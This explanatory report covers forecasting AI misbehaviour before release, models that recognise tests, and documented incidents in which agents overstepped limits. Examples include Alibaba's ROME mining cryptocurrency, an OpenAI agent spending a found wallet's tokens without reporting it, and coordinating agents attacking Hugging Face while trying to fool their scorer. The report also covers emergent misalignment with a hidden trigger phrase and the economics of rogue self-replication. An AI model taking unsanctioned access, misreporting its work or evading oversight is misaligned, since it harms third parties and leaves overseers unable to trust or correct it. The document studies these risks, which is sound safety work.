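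The researchers take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, they run the same checks on real conversations with the new model. OpenAI's usual test prompts can't provide this forecast directly, because the company chose them for their difficulty, and it warns that error rates on them don't represent average traffic.

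The main trial was on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. These are some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
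| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of misstated tool results would roughly triple. But its forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser tool to do sums while behaving as though it had run a search, was too low by a factor of 21. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about three.

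Many rates barely change from one model to the next, so assuming no change is often a good prediction. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score over all 20 was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most want to know about these categories, but nobody can identify them until the actual rates are known. Among 13 large changes over three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 12 times, compared with 7 times for the difficult test prompts.

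Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were also made after the model's release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, when the model was already in use but they had not yet looked at the outcomes. The first set showed no statistically significant advantage over assuming no change or over the difficult prompts.

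To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's conversations using GPT-5.4 itself. Because the model and the users' messages were the same, any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. This gap explained most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Ordinary engineering may therefore fix much of the problem, for example by running the model through the same software that serves customers.

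The method can also find types of misbehaviour that nobody has named, which the methods for forecasting abilities can't do. A program searches the simulated replies for problems outside the 20 categories. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, the search found it. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. In real GPT-5.4 conversations, the search found nothing new. The researchers conclude that no new type of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 2.9 replies per 100,000, assuming the search catches every type with at least ten cases in the sample. A behaviour just below that limit would still occur nearly 2,900 times in 100 million replies.

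### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

A simulation describes only the version of the model that the developer runs in it. Further training can change behaviour in areas that seem unrelated to the training material. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without mentioning them. The model then gave hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

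Training on the same insecure code did not lead the model to give hostile answers when Betley and colleagues altered the requests so that the user wanted the code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. One explanation is that only the original examples taught the model something general about the kind of assistant it was supposed to be. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model gave hostile answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

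Before publishing, the researchers also checked whether the result would surprise others. They showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Those researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. These ratings are better evidence than recollections afterwards, although rating how surprising a result would be is different from forecasting how likely it is.

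GPT-4o could already write hostile sentences, so tracking its abilities would have given no warning of this change. Replaying ordinary conversations with the retrained model might well have revealed the change. For the version that needed a trigger phrase, this could have worked only if a user had happened to type the phrase.

### Models that recognise tests

Tests predict how a model will behave in use only if it behaves the same way in both settings. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, undermines that assumption. Researchers often measure it by checking whether the model remarks, in the reasoning it writes before answering, that the situation looks like a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that the share of test runs with such remarks rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during one OpenAI training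 run.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. A tester will then measure a rate of 10 per cent multiplied by the share of tests the model fails to recognise:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 20.6% | 7.9% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 10% |

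The tester would see steady improvement from one version to the next even though users saw none. The tester can't tell from the measured rate whether the model has become better behaved or better at spotting tests.

Apollo and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Covert misbehaviour by one of them, o3, fell from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent, but OpenAI cautions that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have distorted the results. OpenAI later wrote that current models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no serious misbehaviour in early tests but did not think it had learnt much, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

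Written remarks are an imperfect measure because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and classify each as a test or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of records from every group of conventional tests and 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The format often made the tests recognisable, for instance when they read like exam questions. GPT-5.2 raised the possibility of a test much less often while working. It remarked that someone was testing its conduct in 27 per cent of runs in tests designed to provoke deception, and in about 1 per cent in tests for cheating. These figures don't measure how much recognising a test changed its behaviour.

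Models are less likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests because the opening messages come from real users. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of them as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. For behaviour common enough to appear in a sample, replayed conversations are therefore better evidence than invented dilemmas of what a model will do in use. Developers still need invented situations to study rare and dangerous behaviour, although models can recognise these tests most easily.

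### Long tasks, live systems and other agents

An agent has many more chances to misbehave in one task than a chatbot has in one reply. If the chance of misbehaviour is 1 in 100,000 at each step, it is about 0.5 per cent over a task of 500 steps. This calculation is for independent steps, but an agent's steps depend on earlier ones. An agent that finds a password at step 40 faces different choices at step 41, and one odd decision can lead to a series of others.

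Testing long tasks often enough to find rare behaviour is also expensive. AISI gave two OpenAI models a simulated company network to break into, without planting a route for them to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the median attempt by the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, the 300,000 attempts needed to detect a behaviour that occurs in 1 attempt in 100,000 would cost about $50 million. The test also illustrates how hard it is to anticipate an agent's path, because a configuration error gave the models an unintended way to reach protected parts of the network.

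Developers can't replay an agent's work as they would a chat. The agent may have edited files, searched the web or sent messages, and its next step depends on the results. Letting an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another model to simulate the tools by generating plausible results for each action. At first, a third model that compared real and simulated records mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce, when the researchers gave the simulating model the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services.

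This experiment used about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with coding agents. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own work, it misbehaved at a similar rate in simulation as in real use, which suggests that the simulation is realistic. The result is weaker evidence that the method can forecast a new model's behaviour, because a new model may act in ways the old records don't cover.

Outsiders have less data to work with. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran the replay method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts of real ChatGPT misbehaviour were off by a factor of roughly three on average. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely related to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll think this is because the old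 conversations are short and contain little of that work.

Agents also affect one another. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, and 1,000 form almost half a million, before counting larger groups. Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argue that agents that behave acceptably alone can cause harm together. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another contributed to a 15-minute collapse in American share prices. They also cite an experiment in which groups of language models developed shared conventions without central coordination. When the SIPRI researchers wrote, companies had no arrangement for testing their agents together. A developer that has tested its own agent thoroughly may therefore know little about how it will behave with other companies' agents.

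### Two tests that ranked the same models differently

In September 2026 AISI published a simulation that shows how much a forecast can depend on the test. AISI gave agents security tasks in a simulated internet and recorded whether they attacked software outside the task's scope without being asked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did it occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to specify which systems were in scope.

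Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the other models did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A test that counted requests for permission as a sign of caution would have rated Astra the safest of the three.

OpenAI's tests put the two newer models in the opposite order, and OpenAI concluded that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures for going beyond the authorised target as 48 per cent for Sol and 0 per cent for Astra. Both sets of results can be correct, because the tasks, instructions and opportunities differed.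 But a customer couldn't have used either set to predict how often Astra would overstep in their own systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised six days after publication, acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

The 29.2 per cent figure is also not an estimate of how often Astra does this in use, because AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, and most users never give an agent a task of this kind. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation. A model that suspects it is in a simulation might behave better because testers are watching, or worse because no real system is at stake, so the direction of the effect is unclear. AISI says only that it is possible Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

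The difficulty of a task may also affect whether an agent misbehaves. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that one of AISI's own test agents tried to deceive real people in July, and that AISI suggested nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. If so, testers could forecast some misbehaviour from how hard a task is for the agent. But AISI found that difficulty was not the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

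AISI considers information from past incidents valuable for assessing new models, and expects that it can scale up its methods to find related failures. It says that how to find failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open technical question.

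## How agents obtain money, computing power and access they were not given

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with almost any goal would try to gain resources unless its designers prevented it, because money, energy and computing power help with almost everything. Even a machine built only to play chess could play better with more computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012 and called such aims instrumental, meaning that an agent pursues them because they help it achieve something else. Both made this prediction long before any system behaved this way. The argument doesn't assume malice, and it doesn't imply that every agent will take resources it wasn't given. An agent that already has what it needs gains little from more, and one whose owner is watching may end up worse off if it tries.

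Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about agents that plan how to reach their goals, but reinforcement learning can lead to the same behaviour with less planning. Suppose a model attempts a task 1,000 times, and a program rewards every attempt that ends in the right result, whatever the method. If the task can be done by ordinary means, 400 ordinary attempts might pass, along with 5 that got round a restriction, so about 99 per cent of the rewards reinforce ordinary work. If a fault makes the task impossible by ordinary means, only those 5 pass, and every reward reinforces getting round restrictions.

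### Telling a drive from a step

An agent might take money because it needs it to finish a job, or because training has given it a tendency to gather money whatever the job. The difference matters for the spread of AI because an agent that takes resources only for a task stops when the task ends, while one with a standing drive for resources would keep adding to what it had from one job to the next. Developers can make taking for a task rarer by repairing faulty tasks and supplying what the work requires.

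A single act can look the same in both cases, but the two explanations predict different things over many tasks:

| Situation | Step towards a task | Standing drive |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can finish with what it has | Takes nothing | Still takes something |
| It finds more than the task needs | Takes about what it needs | Takes as much as it can |
| The task is over | Stops | Keeps its gains and looks for more |
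| It moves to an unrelated task | Takes whatever that task lacks | Goes after money, computing power or access again |

The best evidence would come from an experiment in which researchers gave many copies of an agent the same task, put an obstacle in the way of half of them, and checked whether any copy in the other half took something it had not been given. Most of the evidence comes instead from incidents that people reconstructed afterwards. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to find out whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular reinforcement learning runs had taught it the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

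### Mining, a borrowed wallet and a gym class

Alibaba's ROME agent comes closest to showing a standing drive. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, describes training it with reinforcement learning for software work and other multi-step tasks. During training, Alibaba's cloud firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach internal systems, and some looked like traffic from cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations.

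The team first suspected an intruder or a configuration error. But the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals over several training runs, and they coincided with times when ROME was using tools and running code. The team found from the logs that the agent itself had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The measures the team used to track the training had given no warning.

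*Let It Flow* doesn't name the tasks ROME was working on or describe any obstacle. The prompts hadn't asked for mining, and the tasks didn't require it. The paper calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of training, an awkward label because an instrumental step has to help with something, and the paper doesn't identify what the mining helped with. It also doesn't give the amount mined, the account that received it or the agent's reasoning. ROME might have had a general tendency to acquire money, or it might have reproduced a pattern from the public code in its training data, with no use for the coins. Knowing whether ROME could spend the coins, and whether it ever tried to, would help to decide between these explanations.

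On 26 June 2026, OpenAI was training an internal model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family. The task was to update a prototype program for trading cryptocurrency and publish its contracts, which are small programs that run on a blockchain. The agent had to publish them on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network, which charges a publishing fee in test tokens. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* quotes OpenAI's statement that it had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from one it found itself.

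The agent first tried to get free test tokens and failed. It then checked 362 addresses that belonged to publicly known recovery phrases, which are strings of words that anyone can use to generate an account's secret keys. One account held enough to pay the fee, and the agent used it. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the agent's written reasoning, in which it asked whether using the funds was ethical and concluded that they were worthless and effectively abandoned. The agent didn't mention in its final report on the task where the money had come from.

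OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September, 13 weeks after it happened, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* adds that the company had expanded its internal monitoring that month. Nobody has identified the wallet's owner, and OpenAI has not published the amount taken.

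This case is consistent with an agent taking funds as a step towards finishing a task. The agent first looked for a permitted source of funds, then for an account with enough to cover the fee, and no report describes it taking anything beyond that. Test tokens have no market value, so the owner lost no money. The agent gave this lack of value as one of its reasons, so we can't tell from the incident whether it would have spent real currency. OpenAI drew the narrower conclusion that a model can act on its own judgement about likely harm instead of getting the owner's permission.

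Ordinary users have run into the same problem. Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, wanted an agent to book gym classes that filled up quickly. He used OpenClaw, software that turns a model into an agent, with Anthropic's Claude. The Indian Express (2026) reports that the agent found weak controls in the gym's booking system that let it reserve places long before booking opened. Bird was fourth on one waiting list and asked whether he could move up. The agent tested whether it could cancel other people's places, and in doing so removed the person at the top of the list. Bird told it to put the person back, but it couldn't.

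In this case the agent took access to a booking system and another member's place in a queue, and its own user noticed. Bird had asked a question, and the agent treated it as an instruction. A more careful system would have told him that he could move up only by displacing someone else. The agent used the access for its user's bookings, as we would expect if it took the access as a step towards its task. Bird wrote that the skills that make a model good at understanding large programs also make it good at finding their weaknesses. If so, a developer trying only to build a better programmer may also make an agent better at getting into systems.

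### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest case began when OpenAI tested the hacking skill of several models on ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

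On 8 July OpenAI began experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Some had to exploit a flaw that, unknown to the test's creators, couldn't be exploited. These agents were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. They discovered signs of one another in a software service they shared, and one of them set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

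Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. They thought they couldn't use it because they expected the scorer to read their records and reject a flag obtained improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have passed. Instead, they spent days trying to tamper with the test or their own records, and attacked Hugging Face for clues. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be looking more for information on how the scorer worked than for answer keys. Earlier accounts, including OpenAI's, had said they were looking for answers.

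The agents gained access to Hugging Face's internal systems, using other organisations' exposed credentials along the way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. In a separate test run, another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Access gained by one agent can therefore pass to another and accumulate across tasks, even if no agent has a lasting drive to accumulate it.

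METR's findings mostly suggest that the agents were taking a step towards a task, but that description seems to understate the scale of what they did. From 9 July until the attack began two days later, most activity on the board was about how to fool the scorer. One agent acted as a coordinator and, during its active periods, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 per cent of the messages and files concerned the attack.

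Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to produce information for the others. This would be surprising from an agent interested only in its own score, although some of those agents believed they had already disqualified themselves and so risked little. It is also unclear whether the agents would have stopped once they could pass, since many of the runs ended early on 12 July for reasons METR didn't know.

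Hugging Face's automated security detected the intrusion and correctly classed it as an attack but didn't alert a person, according to Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He told Science News Explores, in *Uh oh! AI agents broke free and went on a hacking spree*, that the agents spent about two and a half days inside and that OpenAI took a week to find out its agents had escaped. Scientific American quotes OpenAI as saying it identified its agent "after investigating". *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports instead that OpenAI didn't know until Hugging Face told it weeks later. But the attack began on 11 July and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July, so the delay can't have been much more than a week.

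### What METR's incident collection can measure

Single incidents don't show how common this behaviour is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* brings together 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. It draws on three sources:

- 18 cases came from METR's own tests of models that companies had shared with it.
- 24 came from public documents. Of these, Anthropic's reports on its models supplied 21 and an OpenAI blog post supplied 3.
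- 2 came from companies that asked METR not to name them.

METR gives each case an overreach score for how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and a deception score for what it did to hide its actions. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest level the agent stays within its task, and at the highest it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the cases within each level by how hard the overreach would have been for a human and how hard the deception would have been to discover.

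In 25 of the 44 cases there was some of both. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR judged that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught every case. However, when METR examined records from the Hugging Face agents in the July incident, it found that about 7 per cent contained passages the agents had successfully falsified, though always on a small scale.

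Like the 26 cases in *AI Finds A Way*, the collection can't show how often agents misbehave. METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. Almost half the cases come from Anthropic's reports, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's models misbehave more than others, because Anthropic may just publish more. METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept private. The scores also don't separate agents that acquired something from agents that, for example, lied about finishing a job.

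METR built the collection for a wider study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR examined whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It considered the agents' means, motive and opportunity.

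It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust, and appeared far from able to keep one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. This judgement is about what could have happened in February and March 2026, and METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months. The July agents spent days on a joint project that nobody had authorised, but they were not a clear example of a rogue deployment because OpenAI had launched them.

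Any of the companies could have withdrawn from the study without METR disclosing it, and they could remove private information about themselves from the report. METR says that it stands by its conclusions but sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The report is therefore better evidence that a risk existed than that the risk was small.

### What agents did when researchers were watching

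Some tests, such as AISI's RepliBench, measure whether agents can acquire resources when instructed to. To learn what agents do without that instruction, researchers have to give them other work and some freedom.

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email and chat accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. The researchers sometimes behaved like ordinary users and sometimes tried to make the agents fail. The 11 case studies include agents that used resources uncontrollably, obeyed people who weren't their owners, and disclosed sensitive information. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't.

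Much of this was loss of control over resources, with no sign that the agents were gathering them. An agent that runs up its owner's computing bill spends more of the owner's money, but it may end up with no more resources than it had before. The study was exploratory and selected representative cases, so it did not count how often each kind of failure occurred. It does show that an attacker can gain access through an agent that is not seeking access itself.

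AISI can give a count, because it reviewed every run of one evaluation. It had set seven models to solve a hacking challenge in two simulated networks, with real internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 of the 122 runs. The number of runs for each model in the table follows from AISI's totals:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
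|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in about 21 per cent of its runs and Sol in about 3 per cent. These percentages are less informative than they seem, because the runs affected one another. Most of the actions were part of a single effort by one agent, which created false identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, into accepting malicious code. A maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI says that Sol used an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public view, as the internal model had used leftover key material at OpenAI.

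The activity started on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. They caught it through general monitoring, since nobody had built a system to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI found no real-world harm from the activity, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

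In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going outside its scope. This is consistent with agents going out of scope as a step towards completing their task, though the task's difficulty doesn't explain every run. AISI hadn't told the agents to stay off the wider internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions.

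### Were the agents only doing as they were told?

A sceptic can explain the most dramatic of these incidents without assuming that the agents were seeking resources. The developers had built agents that were good at hacking, asked them to hack, and removed the filters that would normally stop them. OpenAI says its models were operating "under reduced safeguards" in July. Nathan Hamiel, a security expert at Kudelski Security, told Science News Explores that the most likely cause was human error in setting up the tests. He also pointed out that companies benefit from stories about agents too powerful to contain, and that the public knows only what those companies choose to report.

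This explanation best fits four incidents at Anthropic. Anthropic says that its models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that breaks into a real company while believing it is fictional is doing roughly what its testers asked. But The Indian Express reports that an older model sometimes continued after seeing evidence that its targets were real, whereas the newest one stopped when it realised that it was on the open internet. Anthropic later had Claude review 9.2 million test transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe, which suggests that such incidents are rare, if Claude is a reliable judge.

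The explanation is weaker for Hugging Face, because an instruction to exploit a particular program in a test isn't an instruction to attack another company. Some agents acknowledged this. At a security conference in August, OpenAI's representatives showed a message in which an agent wrote that hacking an outside system was against the rules, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Scientific American the behaviour was rogue in the sense that it went far beyond what OpenAI intended. He distinguished this from a model developing malicious goals of its own.

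Cases with ordinary tasks are a better test, because nobody had told those agents to hack anything. Bird had asked for gym bookings, and OpenAI's agent with the test tokens was updating a program. Bourgon describes a case from May in which OpenAI gave agents a spreadsheet task that depended on links they couldn't open. The agents looked for a way out of their restricted environment. Martin reports two more cases from OpenAI. One model, answering a routine question, found an access key online and used it without permission, then made up the figures it still couldn't find. Another solved a problem correctly but had to cite a web source, so it uploaded its own file to the internet to have something to cite.

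Anthropic (2026) describes a similar case from ordinary use. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to try to change his mind.

So agents can overstep without being told to hack. Most of these agents, with ROME the exception, had first met an obstacle and then took or tried to get what they lacked for the task. The sceptical explanation better explains how much agents took. Outside hacking tests, they gained a better place on a waiting list, tokens without market value and the use of someone's key. They gained broad access to other organisations' systems in tests where developers had asked for hacking and removed safeguards.

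Hamiel's point about witnesses is only partly right. Bird reported his own agent, Hugging Face detected the attack on itself, and a member of the public who examined the malicious code in AISI's case had already suspected it. Outsiders also uncovered an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent told the others how to carry on, according to Fortune (2026). A company that wanted to advertise its agents' power would have had little reason to withhold this.

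METR's outside investigation at OpenAI also had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, excluded the compromise of its own infrastructure and could remove private information from the report. METR had about 1,300 agent transcripts, each so long that much of the reading had to be left to AI agents, which METR called "often unreliable". METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also said it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

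Nobody can tell from the published cases how many agents take things they weren't given, and these cases could overstate or understate the problem. They contain little sign of agents building up wealth. ROME is the only agent among them that used computing power to earn money, and its developer already owned the processors.

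## Whether agents can pay for their own spread

Unlike ROME, an agent that spread without anyone's help would have to pay for its own computing power. It would sell a service, use the income to pay for its servers and the model it runs on, and spend the rest on starting a second agent, which would then do the same. In 2023, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the abilities an agent would need to do this: acquiring resources, making copies of itself and coping with new obstacles.

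### How fast a self-funding population would grow

For a population of identical agents, the daily growth rate, g, is roughly:

g = (r − c)/s − d

Suppose an agent earns $12 a day (r), costs $10 a day to run (c) and needs $60 to start a copy (s). It saves $2 a day, so 30 agents that pool their savings can start one new agent every day. With no shutdowns, the population grows by 3.3 per cent a day and doubles in about 21 days. If people shut down 4 per cent of the agents each day (d), an agent lasts 25 days on average. That is less than the 30 days it needs to save for one copy, so the population shrinks.

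These figures are invented, but they show which terms matter most. Each row below changes one of them:

| Change | Growth per day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None (r = $12, c = $10, s = $60, d = 0) | 3.3% | Doubles in 21 days |
| People shut down 4% a day | −0.7% | Halves in about 104 days |
| Running costs rise to $11 | 1.7% | Doubles in 42 days |
| A copy costs only $5 | 40% | Doubles in 2 days |
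| Agents steal their computing power (c = 0) | 20% | Doubles in 4 days |

When the margin is this thin, a 10 per cent rise in running costs halves the growth rate. But if copies are cheap, even a small profit produces very fast growth, so the main question is whether agents can make any profit.

Of the four terms, only c is easy to estimate, because companies publish their prices for models and servers. The cost of a copy depends on what the agent copies, and it should include enough money to run the new agent until it starts earning. The $60 in the example would cover six days. There are no good figures for what agents earn without supervision. Nobody has yet had to shut down a large population of agents, so the share that people could shut down each day is also unknown.

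Real agents would also differ from one another. Suppose 990 out of 1,000 agents run out of money, and the number of remaining agents grows by 3.3 per cent a day. The population would be back to 1,000 after about 140 days. A high failure rate therefore doesn't rule out growth, as long as the copies keep whatever made the originals profitable. But revenue would probably fall as more agents offered the same service. In the example, growth stops once each agent's income drops from $12 to $10.

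### The rogue replication scenario

METR described this danger in detail in November 2024, calling it the rogue replication threat model. In this scenario, a capable model gets beyond its developer's control, perhaps because someone steals or publishes its weights (its parameters). Agents built on it earn money, lawfully or by fraud, and acquire hardware. They multiply and evade attempts to shut them down until there are enough of them to cause serious harm. METR found no decisive barrier to this growth, though it gave the threat lower priority than others.

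The argument that no barrier is decisive relies on most of the steps being ordinary. Agents could pay people to buy graphics processors in shops, order them through intermediaries, or set up front companies to rent them. They could also split into many separate groups, each with its own accounts and security, so that finding one group wouldn't expose the rest. Police already struggle to eliminate networks of human hackers organised this way. None of this requires superhuman ability, but the argument only concerns how hard the agents would be to eliminate. People who accept it can still expect lawful buyers to get nearly all the world's processors.

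Critics reply that rogue agents would lose to lawful competitors. A company can run the same model with a bank account, bulk discounts and no need to hide. If many companies do so, competition pushes the price of AI work down towards the cost of running the model, so r − c approaches zero. An agent that must also pay for secrecy would then lose money on every job. Leading developers also keep improving their models, and an agent that can't obtain the newer ones would lose customers to competitors that can. Agents also become easier to notice as they use more money and hardware.

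Defenders of the scenario answer that the agents don't have to outcompete the leading companies. They only have to earn slightly more than they spend, and lawful competition doesn't remove the income from fraud or make stolen computing power more expensive. The agents could also switch to a better model whenever someone published or stole one. This answer works better for criminal agents than for honest ones, but crime also leads to more shutdowns, because victims complain and the owners of hijacked servers notice the bill. In the example, free computing power raises the growth rate to 20 per cent a day. To cancel that growth, investigators would have to remove more than a fifth of the agents every day, which would probably be easier if every server had an owner looking for the cause of the extra cost.

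Even if such agents could survive, there are reasons to rank other threats higher. AI companies run far more copies of better models on their own hardware, and some of those copies help write the code for the next model. A misbehaving agent inside a company would have resources and access without having to earn money. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes work on loss of control across the industry, the automation of AI research, and monitoring. That work is consistent with this ranking, but the report doesn't explain the ranking. Replication can still be a useful measure of risk, since an agent that can't keep itself running is probably less dangerous on its own.

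*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variation on the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts that the first wave of self-replicating agents will appear in mid-2026, after someone publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model. It forecasts about 100,000 running agents by November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. A wave that started with 1,000 agents would have to double roughly every three weeks to reach 100,000 in five months. There is no public evidence of a population close to that size. Agents that hid well would leave little evidence, but 100,000 of them would find it hard to take jobs, rent servers and commit fraud without many people noticing.

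In the scenario, the spread mostly begins when someone decides to release an agent, rather than when an agent does something its owner didn't foresee. Most of the agents start with money and instructions to earn more, which come from people who want a share of the income. They count as rogue in the scenario because nobody can control them after their release.

### Copying a prompt or copying a model

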